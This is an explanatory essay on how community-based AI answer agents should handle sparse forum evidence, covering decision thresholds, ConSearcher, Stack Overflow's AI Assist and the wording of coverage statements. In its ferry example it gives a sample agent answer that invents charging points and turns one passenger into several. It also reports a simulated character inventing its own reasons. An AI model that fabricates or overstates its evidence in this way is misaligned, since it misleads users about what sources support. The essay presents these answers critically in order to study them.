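| Answer | Independent, current accounts agree on what the user asked | If ten passengers had each taken a folding e-bike aboard this year |
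| Answer the covered parts only | The posts settle some parts and not others | Report the one crossing three years ago and leave the current rule open |
| Widen the search and say so | Evidence about something close would still help | Search for the company's other routes, and name them |
| Ask the user a question | The posts give different advice for different circumstances | Ask whether she is boarding on foot or with a car |
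| Give a labelled fallback | The model's own knowledge is probably good, and the user can check it | Explain why transport companies worry about lithium batteries |
| Send the question to people | Somebody probably knows, and the user has time to wait | Suggest the booking office for the rule and a cycling forum for what staff do |
| Decline | A wrong answer could do serious harm | If she asked whether a damaged battery is safe to keep in a cabin |

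A partial answer is the sensible starting point for most community questions, because people usually ask several things at once and the posts rarely cover them all. For the parts the posts don't cover, the agent can give a general answer or none.

Widening the search can bring in advice that doesn't apply, such as American mortgage tips for a New Zealander, and extra rounds of search can make an agent less likely to decline when it should. An agent that widens its search therefore needs to compare the new posts with the original question and tell the user what it changed. For example, "Nobody mentions this route, but two people took e-bikes on the company's other ferry" is useful, but it would mislead the user without the first clause.

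Asking the user a question helps when the agent has good posts but can't tell which ones apply. Before building ConSearcher, Wu and colleagues gave their plain retrieval pipeline to ten people, and seven felt that it didn't understand their needs. One, a master's student, found its advice on digital education too general for his situation. Answering a question takes effort, and the user will expect a better answer in return. If every post about the ferry concerns foot passengers, asking how the user is travelling is worthwhile only if the agent is prepared to tell a driver that it found nothing relevant.

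### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs $c$, and declining is worth 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is $p - (1-p)c$, so the agent should answer when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The calculation is the same as for an exam that deducts points for errors, except that $c$ is now the harm to a user. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, then $c = 4$ and the threshold is $4/5$, or 0.80.

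Declining is rarely worth exactly nothing, though. The agent could give the traveller the company's phone number, and she might get a reliable answer in five minutes. If the best alternative is worth $r$, the agent should answer when

$$p - (1-p)c > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+r}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 4$ and $r = 0.2$, the threshold rises to $4.2/5 = 0.84$. C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. A machine did best by rejecting a character, instead of guessing, whenever the probability of its best guess fell below a level set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

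The alternative can also be worth less than nothing, for example if a refusal leaves the user stuck and annoyed.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Alternative worth −0.5 | Alternative worth 0 | Alternative worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| $c = 4$ | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| $c = 9$ | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| $c = 99$ | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.992 |

The last row might suit a question about stopping a prescribed medicine. Forum posts could hardly ever justify 99% confidence in such an answer, so the agent should send the user to a doctor or pharmacist even when it has found many posts.

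The harm from a wrong answer can also depend on which answer the agent gives. A wrong yes may leave the traveller stranded at the dock with a bike she can't take aboard, while a wrong no means she leaves the bike at home and has a duller holiday. A builder might therefore set the penalty at $c = 4$ for a wrong yes and $c = 1$ for a wrong no. With the alternative worth 0.2, the agent should say yes only if yes has at least a 0.84 chance of being correct, and no only if no has at least a 0.60 chance. If the chance that the company allows e-bikes is 0.70, the agent should give neither answer.

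It can still tell her something, because the rule applies to each statement as well as to the whole question. The next table uses $c = 4$ throughout, and its probabilities are invented for the example.

| Statement | Chance that it is right | Expected value | Better than the alternative (0.2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger reported taking a folding e-bike aboard three years ago | 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
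| Cyclists leave their bikes on the car deck, and e-bikes go there too | 0.85 | 0.25 | Just |
| The company allows folding e-bikes now | 0.70 | −0.50 | No |
| There are no rules about charging | 0.50 | −1.50 | No |

This assumes every right statement is equally useful, which overstates the value of the passenger's old report. If the report is worth only 0.4 to her, its expected value is $0.97 \times 0.4 - 0.03 \times 4 = 0.27$, still slightly above the alternative. The agent can also give her both the report and the phone number, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

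### Where the probability could come from

The formula is hard to use because the value of $p$ is unknown. The agent could estimate it from the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers or a detector's score, but none of these can be treated as a probability until someone has compared it with actual results.

To make that comparison, a builder can take past questions with known answers, group them by score and count how many the agent got right in each group. If the agent got 70 of 100 questions right when it scored them at about 0.9, the builder should treat a score of 0.9 as a 70% chance that the answer is right. That estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 61% or as high as 79%.

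The estimate is less reliable when evidence is thin. Questions with known answers tend to be widely discussed, so the agent's record on them will probably overstate its accuracy on obscure ferries. There may be no known answer to check against for a question such as how strict the boarding staff are. A model's confidence can also stay high when the relevant fact is missing, as it did in the tests on fabricated news.

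Some mistakes in $p$ matter far more than others. With $c = 4$, every 0.1 drop in the true probability lowers the value of answering by 0.5. If an agent estimates $p$ at 0.82 and answers when the true value is 0.78, it loses only 0.1 compared with an alternative worth nothing. If it estimates 0.85 when the true value is 0.50, it loses 1.5. Precise thresholds are therefore less important than catching cases where the agent is confident but has almost no evidence. Three or four broad levels, based on how many independent and current accounts address the point, may work as well as a decimal estimate that nobody can justify.

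### When a personal question outruns the posts

ConSearcher, the research tool that Wu and colleagues built, makes questions more personal and then has to find posts to match. A user begins with a query about, for example, a five-day trip to Japan for anime culture. A language model splits the query into factors such as accommodation and sights, and the system fetches the five most relevant posts for each. The model then uses groups of these posts to write profiles of fictional community members who might ask about such a trip. The user chooses a profile and edits it to fit.

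The system then retrieves up to 200 comments relevant to the questions this fictional asker would have, groups them by background and writes profiles of members who might answer, such as an aspiring anime filmmaker. When the user asks the filmmaker a question, the system retrieves the five texts closest to the question and discards any whose cosine similarity to the filmmaker's background is below 0.2.

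That filter tests whether a text suits the character, not whether it answers the question, so it could remove a plain account of train times and keep a chatty post about animation studios. It could also leave the model with fewer than five texts, or none.

The designers expected some characters to have little community data behind them, so they split each reply into two parts. One is based on the retrieved texts and gives references. The other, headed "Answer of genAI", is written by the model from its own knowledge and the character's profile. Keeping this fallback separate from the community answer is an advantage over most products, but the label doesn't show which parts of the community answer are real. When one participant asked a simulated doctoral student why he had chosen to do a PhD, the character told her what he had considered, although his profile was only shaped by real comments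 and no such student had made that choice.

Wu and colleagues tested ConSearcher on 27 people aged 19 to 29. Each participant spent 30 to 40 minutes on each of three tasks: planning a trip to Japan, working out how to combine digital and traditional education, and deciding whether to do a PhD. They used a different tool for each task. One had no profiles, one had profiles of askers only, and ConSearcher had profiles of both askers and answerers. Afterwards they described what they had learned, and the researchers counted the points that participants had related to their own situation.

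| Average per participant | No profiles | Askers only | ConSearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points learned | 5.19 | 5.11 | 6.48 |
| Satisfaction with the information (out of 7) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 5.59 |
| Engagement (out of 7) | 4.97 | 5.02 | 5.62 |
| Clicks on source links | 5.67 | 3.85 | 2.67 |

ConSearcher's users learned significantly more points than users of either other tool and felt more engaged. The researchers counted points from the posts together with points from the "Answer of genAI", so we can't tell whether the extra points came from the community. They also didn't measure accuracy or hallucination, so some of the extra points may have been wrong. ConSearcher's users opened fewer than half as many sources as people who had no profiles. Wu and colleagues say this could mean the tool was efficient or that people relied on it too much.

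The tool with profiles of askers only is the more useful warning for anyone whose agent asks clarifying questions. It helped people work out what they wanted, then gave them general answers. Their average satisfaction was lower than without profiles, though not significantly. Wu and colleagues think the profiles raised expectations that the answers couldn't meet, and that users blamed their own editing and kept trying. They conclude that helping people refine their needs is counterproductive unless the system also has matching information.

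They also suggest that too much personalisation can leave a query with too little matching data, which would make hallucination worse. Rough arithmetic supports the first point. If one in ten of their 21,220 posts about travel in Japan met each condition a user added, independently of the others, four conditions would leave about two posts.

To deal with this, Wu and colleagues propose that a system show users what the community can and cannot offer, for example by grouping what it retrieved by type and amount. When existing posts don't satisfy the user, the system could help write a new one. All three tools already had a map of factors showing the number of relevant posts on each, and participants rated its helpfulness between 5.63 and 5.81 out of 7. The ferry traveller would have learned a lot from a zero beside "battery rules", but less from a five, because a post can mention batteries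 without answering her question.

### How Stack Overflow avoided dead ends

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, returned only answers from its own community in its earlier experiments, then replaced them with a tool that can go beyond those answers. According to Stack Overflow's *AI Assist*, which introduces the new tool, users of the earlier experiments often got irrelevant information or too little context because the supply of answers was limited.

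The replacement, AI Assist, left beta testing on 2 December 2025. Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) describes how it works:

- It searches Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and a second ranking step picks out the most relevant results.
- It presents the top community answers and credits the people who wrote them.
- A language model acts as an "answer auditor". It checks the community-based summary for alternatives, structure and completeness, and adds its own knowledge when it judges that necessary.
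- If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers alone, to prevent what the company calls a "dead-end" experience.

Users who still need help can take their question to the community. Stack Overflow reported positive feedback on how the tool credits its sources.

The auditor deserves more attention than the fallback. When the search finds nothing, an interface can at least put one clear label on the whole answer. When the auditor finds a community answer incomplete, the model adds to it, and the reader has to work out which sentences came from a programmer who had solved the problem. Block quotations help because they mark the community's words. But the same model finds and fills the gaps, and no step in the published design checks whether its additions are right.

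This problem is more pressing for AI Assist because its users asked more about emerging technology than users of the traditional site did, according to Stack Overflow. Few people have posted about a library released last month, and a model may not have learned much about it either. The company responded by using the most up-to-date model for the final step, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

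Stack Overflow has since made AI Assist's sources less prominent. In the beta version, they appeared at the top, already expanded, and product manager Ash Zade described them as the first thing users saw. In March 2026, Stack Overflow announced that AI Assist had switched to an agent that controls its own searches, and that source cards had moved to the bottom of responses "to prioritize the answer". With the cards at the bottom, a reader who stops after the first paragraph is less likely to notice whether any programmer supports what it says. Most of the recent changes were available only on the redesigned site, which Stack Overflow had planned to launch fully in April.

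No later announcement covered here describes a change to the fallback. In October 2026, a Stack Overflow executive answered predictions of the site's death with a list of newer projects, including a knowledge exchange for AI agents. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) doesn't mention AI Assist, but that is no reason to think the company has withdrawn it. The announcements give no figures for how often the model answers alone or how often those answers are right.

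### Is a general answer better than none?

There are two good reasons to fall back on a general answer. First, general answers are often right. The strongest models in Joren and colleagues' tests often answered correctly without sufficient context, and they would probably do better on a common programming error. Second, users who get no answer can go elsewhere. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask an AI agent when they need an answer. If a community agent declines, many of these people will ask a chatbot the same question and get an unlabeled answer from the model's own knowledge, so declining may protect the agent's record without protecting the user from unsupported claims.

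However, people who choose a community agent usually want to hear from someone with experience. One of Wu and colleagues' participants said she would rather talk to a person who had actually been to Japan. A fallback also gives the reader nothing to check. In the full results of Stack Overflow's developer survey (2026), 93% of the 13,945 people who answered a question about cited sources rated such sources at least somewhat important for trusting AI. In answer to another question, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it.

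That last condition explains much of the disagreement. A programmer can run a suggested fix and see within a minute whether it works, so a wrong answer often does little harm. The traveller can test advice about boarding only by turning up with her bike. Stack Overflow's policy may be right for Stack Overflow but wrong for an agent that answers questions about ferries, landlords or rare diseases.

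Readers may also miss the label, and the threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 4 when the reader takes it for users' experience, but only 1 when the reader notices the label and checks. If a share $m$ of readers notice it, the average cost is

$$c = 1 \cdot m + 4(1-m) = 4 - 3m.$$

Now suppose the model's own knowledge is right 70% of the time. Whether the fallback is worthwhile depends on how many readers notice the label and what else the agent could do.

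| Value of the best alternative | Share of readers who must notice the label |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (a dead end that leaves the user worse off) | None: the fallback breaks even if nobody notices |
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.2 (a useful referral) | 78% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores readers who see the label and dismiss a correct answer. The table still shows how the choice depends on how bad it is to refuse. Someone who thinks a refusal is a disaster will want a fallback even if nobody reads its label, but if a good referral is available, the label should be one that nearly everybody notices. Evidence on how many readers notice such labels is poor, and the number varies with the labels' wording and placement.

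Builders should also be careful not to confuse the product's loss with the user's. A user who leaves the site, phones the ferry company and gets a correct answer has done well, but usage figures would record her visit as a failure. If the builder sets $r$ from those figures, the agent will answer too often.

The sensible compromise is to allow fallbacks for general knowledge but not for local facts. A model can explain why lithium batteries are a fire risk and suggest that the traveller find out her battery's capacity before she phones, but it has no comparable basis for telling her what this ferry's crew will accept. Before using a fallback, the agent should say what the posts do and don't cover, so that general advice doesn't replace the missing accounts.

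### What AI answers do to posting

A fallback can solve one user's problem without filling the gap in the evidence for everyone else. If the traveller had asked on a forum, a reply would have become evidence for the next person, but an agent's private answer adds nothing to the collection. Over time, this could make scarce evidence even scarcer. Researchers have looked for this effect most closely on Stack Overflow.

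del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Activity on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release. Wu and colleagues, who cite the study, put the fall at about 16%, growing to around 25% within six months.

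Since then, new questions have almost disappeared. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports 1,304 new questions in July 2026, against 207,000 in March 2014. It attributes the collapse to both AI tools and strict moderation from 2014 onwards, under which nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen applied one method to Stack Overflow and Reddit. Questions fell markedly on Stack Overflow, but they found no evidence of any effect on Reddit communities that dealt with overlapping topics. The more recent study of advice communities on Reddit also found no decline. A likely reason is that a chatbot can replace a stranger's explanation of an error message more easily than a stranger's account of a divorce, though neither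 result proves it.

The kind of question people stop asking also matters. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) analyses more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Easy questions fell sharply, mostly in topics that already had plenty of data, so people seem to have stopped asking mainly where new questions were least needed. Topics with little data gained a larger share of the questions, but they could still have received fewer questions than before because the total shrank. For example, if a site's questions fall by 90% while an obscure topic doubles its share, the topic still loses 80% of its questions.

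Totals also don't show who has left. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) observes that the same overall decline could come from everyone posting less or from opposite changes among different groups. For a community agent, losing people who answer is worse than losing people who ask, because the answers contain the experience. The paper also cites research in which newcomers to Reddit posted more in communities about factual topics, where AI may help them write. Some of those extra posts may contain no experience.

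*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) reviews earlier work by Wang and Zheng, who found that both questions and answers declined after bans on AI-written posts, in communities mostly drawn from Stack Overflow. They attributed part of the fall in questions to the fall in answers. A site may therefore have to choose between more activity and posts that an agent can safely treat as testimony.

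All of this research concerns general chatbots or rules about AI-written posts. None of it measures what happens when a community's own agent answers from the model's knowledge, so the claim that fallbacks reduce posting is only a reasonable inference. A community agent might increase posting if it sends people back to the community's posts. In the 2026 developer survey, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, but 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before.

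### Sending the question to people

When existing posts don't cover a user's situation, an agent can help the user get new evidence by asking other people. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent could detect these gaps and invite the user to describe their situation to the community. The agent already has most of what a good post needs: the question, the user's circumstances and a list of what it searched for without success. It could draft the post, and the user could remove anything too personal before publishing it.

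The best evidence that an interface can lead people back to a community comes from Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*. They built ChatCommunity, a chatbot that answers data science questions from posts on Kaggle, a site where people share code and enter competitions. It shows previews of the posts beside each answer, including their authors, votes and view counts. In a study of 28 learners, people used the previews to reach the original posts and rated the answers as more reliable than the same generated text without previews.

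In a second study, 12 learners compared designs that ranged from bare links to summaries of which methods the community used most. They were happy to vote on a post from inside the chatbot, but most wanted to comment or talk to an author on Kaggle, where they could read the whole discussion. An agent should therefore open the draft on the forum rather than host the conversation.

The studies did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so part of the extra trust may have been misplaced. One participant took likes and views as a sign that many people agreed with a post, though votes are easy to fake on a thinly covered subject. Previews are a good way to bring readers to a post, but readers shouldn't rely on vote counts to decide how much to believe it.

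Few people will accept an invitation to write a post. ChatCommunity's designers cite research suggesting that more than 90% of an online community's members don't actively contribute. In December 2025, Stack Overflow reported that AI Assist's heaviest users were sending up to 6,400 messages a day. The whole site received 1,304 new questions in July 2026, so even if all of them had come through AI Assist, it would have sent the community about 42 questions a day. Messages aren't equivalent to questions, and the dates differ, but providing a button evidently doesn't produce many posts.

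Even a few posted questions could add a lot to a subject with little evidence. Suppose 100 people ask the agent about e-bikes on this ferry over a year, five of them post the question, and two of those posts get a first-hand reply. The agent would then have three first-hand accounts instead of one. If it had given all 100 people a general answer and no way to post the question, it would probably still have only the passenger's account from three years ago.

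The agent should send each question to someone who could know the answer. The ferry company sets the rule on bikes, so a forum is a poor place to ask about it, but passengers know better than the company how strictly staff apply it. Many forum questions never get a reply, so a traveller who sails tomorrow needs a phone number more than help writing a post. The agent can still ask her to write about the crossing when she gets back, whether or not the crew let her take the bike.

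## Wording the limits of the evidence

The traveller has to decide from the agent's wording whether to bring her bike. Good wording leaves her about as confident as the evidence warrants. She should be sure that one passenger took a folding e-bike aboard three years ago, but unsure whether the company would accept hers. An answer can make her too confident about the company's rule, or it can give so many general warnings that she doubts the passenger's report.

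A coverage statement is text or a display that tells the user what the agent searched, what it found and what it did not find. Model developers have published honesty rules that affect how to write one. Researchers have tested how readers respond to expressions of uncertainty, but mostly in answers to factual questions rather than in summaries of forum posts.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

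OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. The October 2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a wrong guess about the ferry's current rule is worse than no answer, even if the guess is hedged. An agent can often avoid hedging by reporting exactly what somebody wrote. For example, "one passenger took a folding e-bike aboard three years ago" is a confident right answer to a narrower question.

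OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. It prefers everyday language to percentages. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply attributes the possible reasons to reports and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects replies that state the reason as fact or only call the matter speculation.

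According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Some of the 2025 wording may have changed too.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also forbids them to create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. An agent that reported the passenger's success but left out the date would break this rule without writing anything false. Anthropic also calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice".

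Under an exception in the constitution, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the presumption clear. By the same reasoning, a community agent could relay passengers' opinions without vouching for them. However, the reader has to be able to presume that every unmarked sentence comes from passengers, and a single one from the model's own knowledge makes that presumption false.

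Models don't always meet the aims these documents set. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's overall compliance with the Model Spec was 87%. That figure covers all kinds of rules, so builders can't use it to predict how well a model will report that its evidence is thin.

### What a coverage statement contains

A full coverage statement has six parts. The forums and search terms in this example are invented, like the rest of the ferry case.

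| Part | In the ferry case | What the reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent searched | Travel and cycling forums, for the ferry's name with "e-bike", "Brompton" and "battery" | That it checked everything, including the company's site |
| How many direct accounts it found | One | That several people agree |
| Who wrote them, and when | A passenger, three years ago | That the account is recent |
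| What they leave uncovered | The current rule, and anything about batteries or charging | That there are no such rules |
| Which sentences come from the model's own knowledge | The explanation of why lithium batteries worry ferry companies | That passengers wrote about it |
| What to do next | Ask the company whether it accepts e-bikes, and up to what battery size | That there is nothing left to check |

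The count should include only separate experiences, so the comment that repeats the passenger's story should be left out. The software should take the counts, dates and search terms from its own records, because a model can invent details of its search just as it can invent a boarding rule.

Few answers need all six parts. If forty passengers had described boarding with e-bikes this year, the count and the dates would be enough. When the evidence is thin, what it doesn't cover matters most and belongs beside the claim it limits. For example, "three years ago" should come before "a passenger took one aboard", so that readers who stop there still see the date. The search terms can go behind a link. OpenAI similarly recommends that a model accounting for the side effects of its advice or actions give the key points first and the full record on request.

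### Three answers to the traveller

An agent that fills the gaps might write:

> Yes, you can take a folding e-bike on this ferry, and passengers report no trouble boarding. You can leave it on the car deck and use the charging points there.

An agent with a standard disclaimer might write:

> Folding e-bikes may be allowed on this ferry. Policies can change and online posts may be inaccurate, so please check before you travel.

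An agent with a specific coverage statement might write:

> I found one passenger who took a folding e-bike on this ferry, three years ago. In the travel and cycling forums I searched, I found nothing more recent and nothing about batteries or charging. I suggest asking the ferry company whether it accepts e-bikes now and whether it limits battery size. Some transport companies do, because lithium batteries can catch fire, but that is general knowledge and doesn't come from the posts.

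Nobody has tested these three answers on readers, but their likely effects are easy to compare.

| What the traveller would probably believe | Gaps filled | Standard disclaimer | Coverage statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many passengers have done this | Several | She can't tell | One |
| Whether the company allows it now | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| Whether she can charge the battery aboard | Yes | She may not think to ask | Unknown, and worth asking |
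| What she should do | Turn up with the bike | Check something, somewhere | Ask the company two questions |

The first answer contains an invented detail, the charging points. It also changes one passenger to "passengers", an example of strengthening, which means stating something more firmly or generally than the source does.

The second answer contains no false sentence, so it would pass a check for factual errors. But its warning would fit equally well under an answer backed by fifty accounts from last month. A builder can quickly test a caveat by checking whether it could move unchanged from a thinly supported answer to a well-supported one. If it could, the reader learns nothing from it about the evidence. The word "may" is also ambiguous, because "e-bikes may be taken aboard" can express either doubt or permission.

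The third answer is the longest and still doesn't settle whether she can bring the bike, but she learns who can settle it and what to ask.

### Four statements about absence

Someone shortening an answer can easily turn "I found nothing about charging" into "there are no charging rules." Other claims fall between these two, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | What it describes | What would justify it |
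|---|---|---|
| "I found no posts" | The search | A record of the queries and of the posts the agent opened |
| "No one has posted" | The whole collection | Varied searches that would almost certainly have found such a post |
| "Posters report no problem" | The accounts that exist | Accounts from people who would have mentioned a problem |
| "There is no problem" | The ferry | The company's own rule, or a large and representative set of crossings |

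An agent can nearly always say that it found no post on a subject, but it can rarely say that none exists. With a weak search tool, three failed searches can still leave a one in three chance that the post exists, and the author may also have deleted it or written it in another language. Similarly, an agent that finds twelve trouble-free accounts can report them but can't conclude that there is no problem, since twelve such accounts are compatible with a problem that affects one passenger in five.

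Phrases such as "no reported problems" hide these differences. The phrase is true both when 12 passengers described smooth crossings and when nobody has written about e-bikes on this ferry. Readers will probably find it reassuring in both cases. An agent can avoid this by stating who could have reported a problem, with wording such as "None of the 12 passengers who described boarding with an e-bike mentioned a refusal" or "I found no posts about boarding with an e-bike".

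An agent that says "I found no posts" should also say where it looked, for example by adding "in the forums I searched". Otherwise, a user may think that the agent checked the company's conditions of carriage and found nothing there on the question.

### How readers respond to expressions of uncertainty

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on wording in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

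First-person wording, such as "I found one account", may work better because it makes clear that the agent is the one who doesn't know. A reader could take "It's not clear whether the ferry takes e-bikes" to mean that the company has been evasive.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares models' confidence in their answers with the confidence that readers inferred. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates came closer to that confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The finding on length is a reason to keep coverage statements short, since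 readers might take a long account of a fruitless search as a sign of thoroughness.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, describes earlier work in which hedging lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and readers accept 90% of unhedged answers and 60% of hedged ones.

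| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 | 27 |
| The same hedge on all 100 answers | 42 | 18 |
| A hedge on 30 answers, 20 of them wrong | 60 | 21 |

When the agent hedges every answer, readers lose 21 right answers and avoid 9 wrong ones, whereas with selective hedging they lose 3 and avoid 6. The wording of the hedge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the agent puts it. A community agent can count the independent and current accounts behind each claim, which gives it a reasonable guide to where to hedge.

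Agents also have to choose how finely to mark uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with three levels of detail. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking the whole answer or the relationships between items made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking relationships also made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. A coverage statement could have the same side effect, which is a good reason to name in it the check the reader still has to make.

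The largest of the 2026 studies is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). The team, several of whom worked at Meta, interviewed eight AI users, surveyed 1,000 more in the United States and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. The experiment used questions about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and compared answers with no indicator to answers with confidence labels, percentages, other confidence displays or sources.

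The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy participants thought the chatbot was. Those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

The interviews help explain why a confidence figure on its own helps people so little. Some participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. The ferry traveller would therefore learn more from "one passenger, three years ago" than from "85% confident".

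### The case against warnings

Some designers argue that users skip warnings, and that those who read them decide the product is no good. There is evidence for both claims. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people often left source links unopened, and Kim and colleagues found that doubt lowered confidence in the system as a whole. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and said the changes reflected user feedback.

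The objection is strongest against the standard disclaimer, which readers have good reason to skip because it is always the same. It is weaker against a coverage statement, which is specific to each question and includes some of what the user wanted to know. For example, someone looking for other passengers' accounts will want to know that the search found only one. This argument is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared a general warning with a specific account of what a search had found.

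Admitting a limit may also do less damage than hiding one. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants found a correct answer with a low-confidence label confusing but acceptable. They considered a wrong answer with a high-confidence label a serious fault, and one said it would probably make him stop using AI. Another saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. These are eight people's reactions to imagined situations, so they are weak evidence of what customers would do.

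In the long run, an agent's record of accuracy probably matters more than its wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding that people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. But people can judge accuracy only if they find out whether the answer was right, and the traveller won't until she reaches the dock. For questions like hers, the coverage statement may be the only information about reliability that people get in time to use.

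### Showing the evidence

A display can convey some of this faster than sentences. The simplest is a count for each subtopic, such as "Boarding with a folding e-bike: 1 account, three years ago" and "Battery rules: none found". ConSearcher's map showed similar counts of relevant posts, but a count of people who describe the experience in question is more useful.

Reddit Answers already shows much of its evidence. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, each quotation has a tag that names the community and links to the comment. A panel headed "Generated from these posts" lists the threads with their scores and numbers of comments. These figures measure attention, and a thread with 400 comments might include only one person who has taken an e-bike on the ferry. The number of firsthand accounts and their dates would be more useful to the reader.

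Quotations can also preserve the first-person wording that Reddit Answers mostly strips from its own text. "They let me on with mine" is hard to mistake for a rule. When an agent has to paraphrase, it can still attribute the experience to the passenger. When the total is small, the agent should give numbers, such as "three of the four passengers", instead of "many" or "most", so that readers can judge for themselves.

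Agents should present single accounts differently from repeated patterns. CanAnswer, the health agent built for *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition*, answers questions about colorectal cancer from material that medical teams prepared or doctors verified, then separately adds one relevant case from a collection of 246 posts on RED. In a test with 24 people, those who used CanAnswer remembered significantly more than those who used the community sites and a language model, though the test doesn't show how much the cases contributed. Participants and six medical experts found the cases practical and comforting but doubted the credibility of posts from RED. Because the case is separate from the medical answer, readers who distrust it can ignore it and still use the answer.

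Learners who tried designs for ChatCommunity, the coding chatbot that Wang and colleagues built, found summaries of the community's views especially good at inspiring trust. But a summary of two posts can look the same as a summary of two hundred, so readers may trust it more than the evidence warrants. When an agent has only one or two accounts, it could show them instead of summarizing them.

Links alone may help or mislead readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even though the support was weak. The way a page presents its sources also affects whether people use them. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people engaged more with evidence that opened in a dropdown on the page, and recommend building source information into the interface.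 When the evidence is one short forum comment, the agent can print the whole text.

Google Search has shown notices about whole sets of results, warning users when it found few good matches, when results on a subject were changing quickly, and when the results might not be reliable. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and found that about 1% produced a notice. The reliability notices were especially rare, and they came and went over short periods even when the results were nearly the same. They stopped appearing in August 2024, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. The researchers' own models identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked.

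A warning that appears rarely and erratically misses some poorly supported answers and can also make them seem more reliable, because users who have seen it once may take its absence as approval. A community agent can avoid this by showing the number and dates of accounts on every answer, including the well-supported ones. The traveller will notice "1 account" more readily if she has seen "38 accounts" on her earlier questions.

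### What medicine does with thin evidence

Medical reviewers have worked on the same problem for decades. Many use GRADE, which rates certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that some results went unpublished. Most of these faults have counterparts in the ferry case. The posts about ordinary bicycles are indirect evidence, a single crossing gives an imprecise estimate, and passengers who never got aboard may not have posted.

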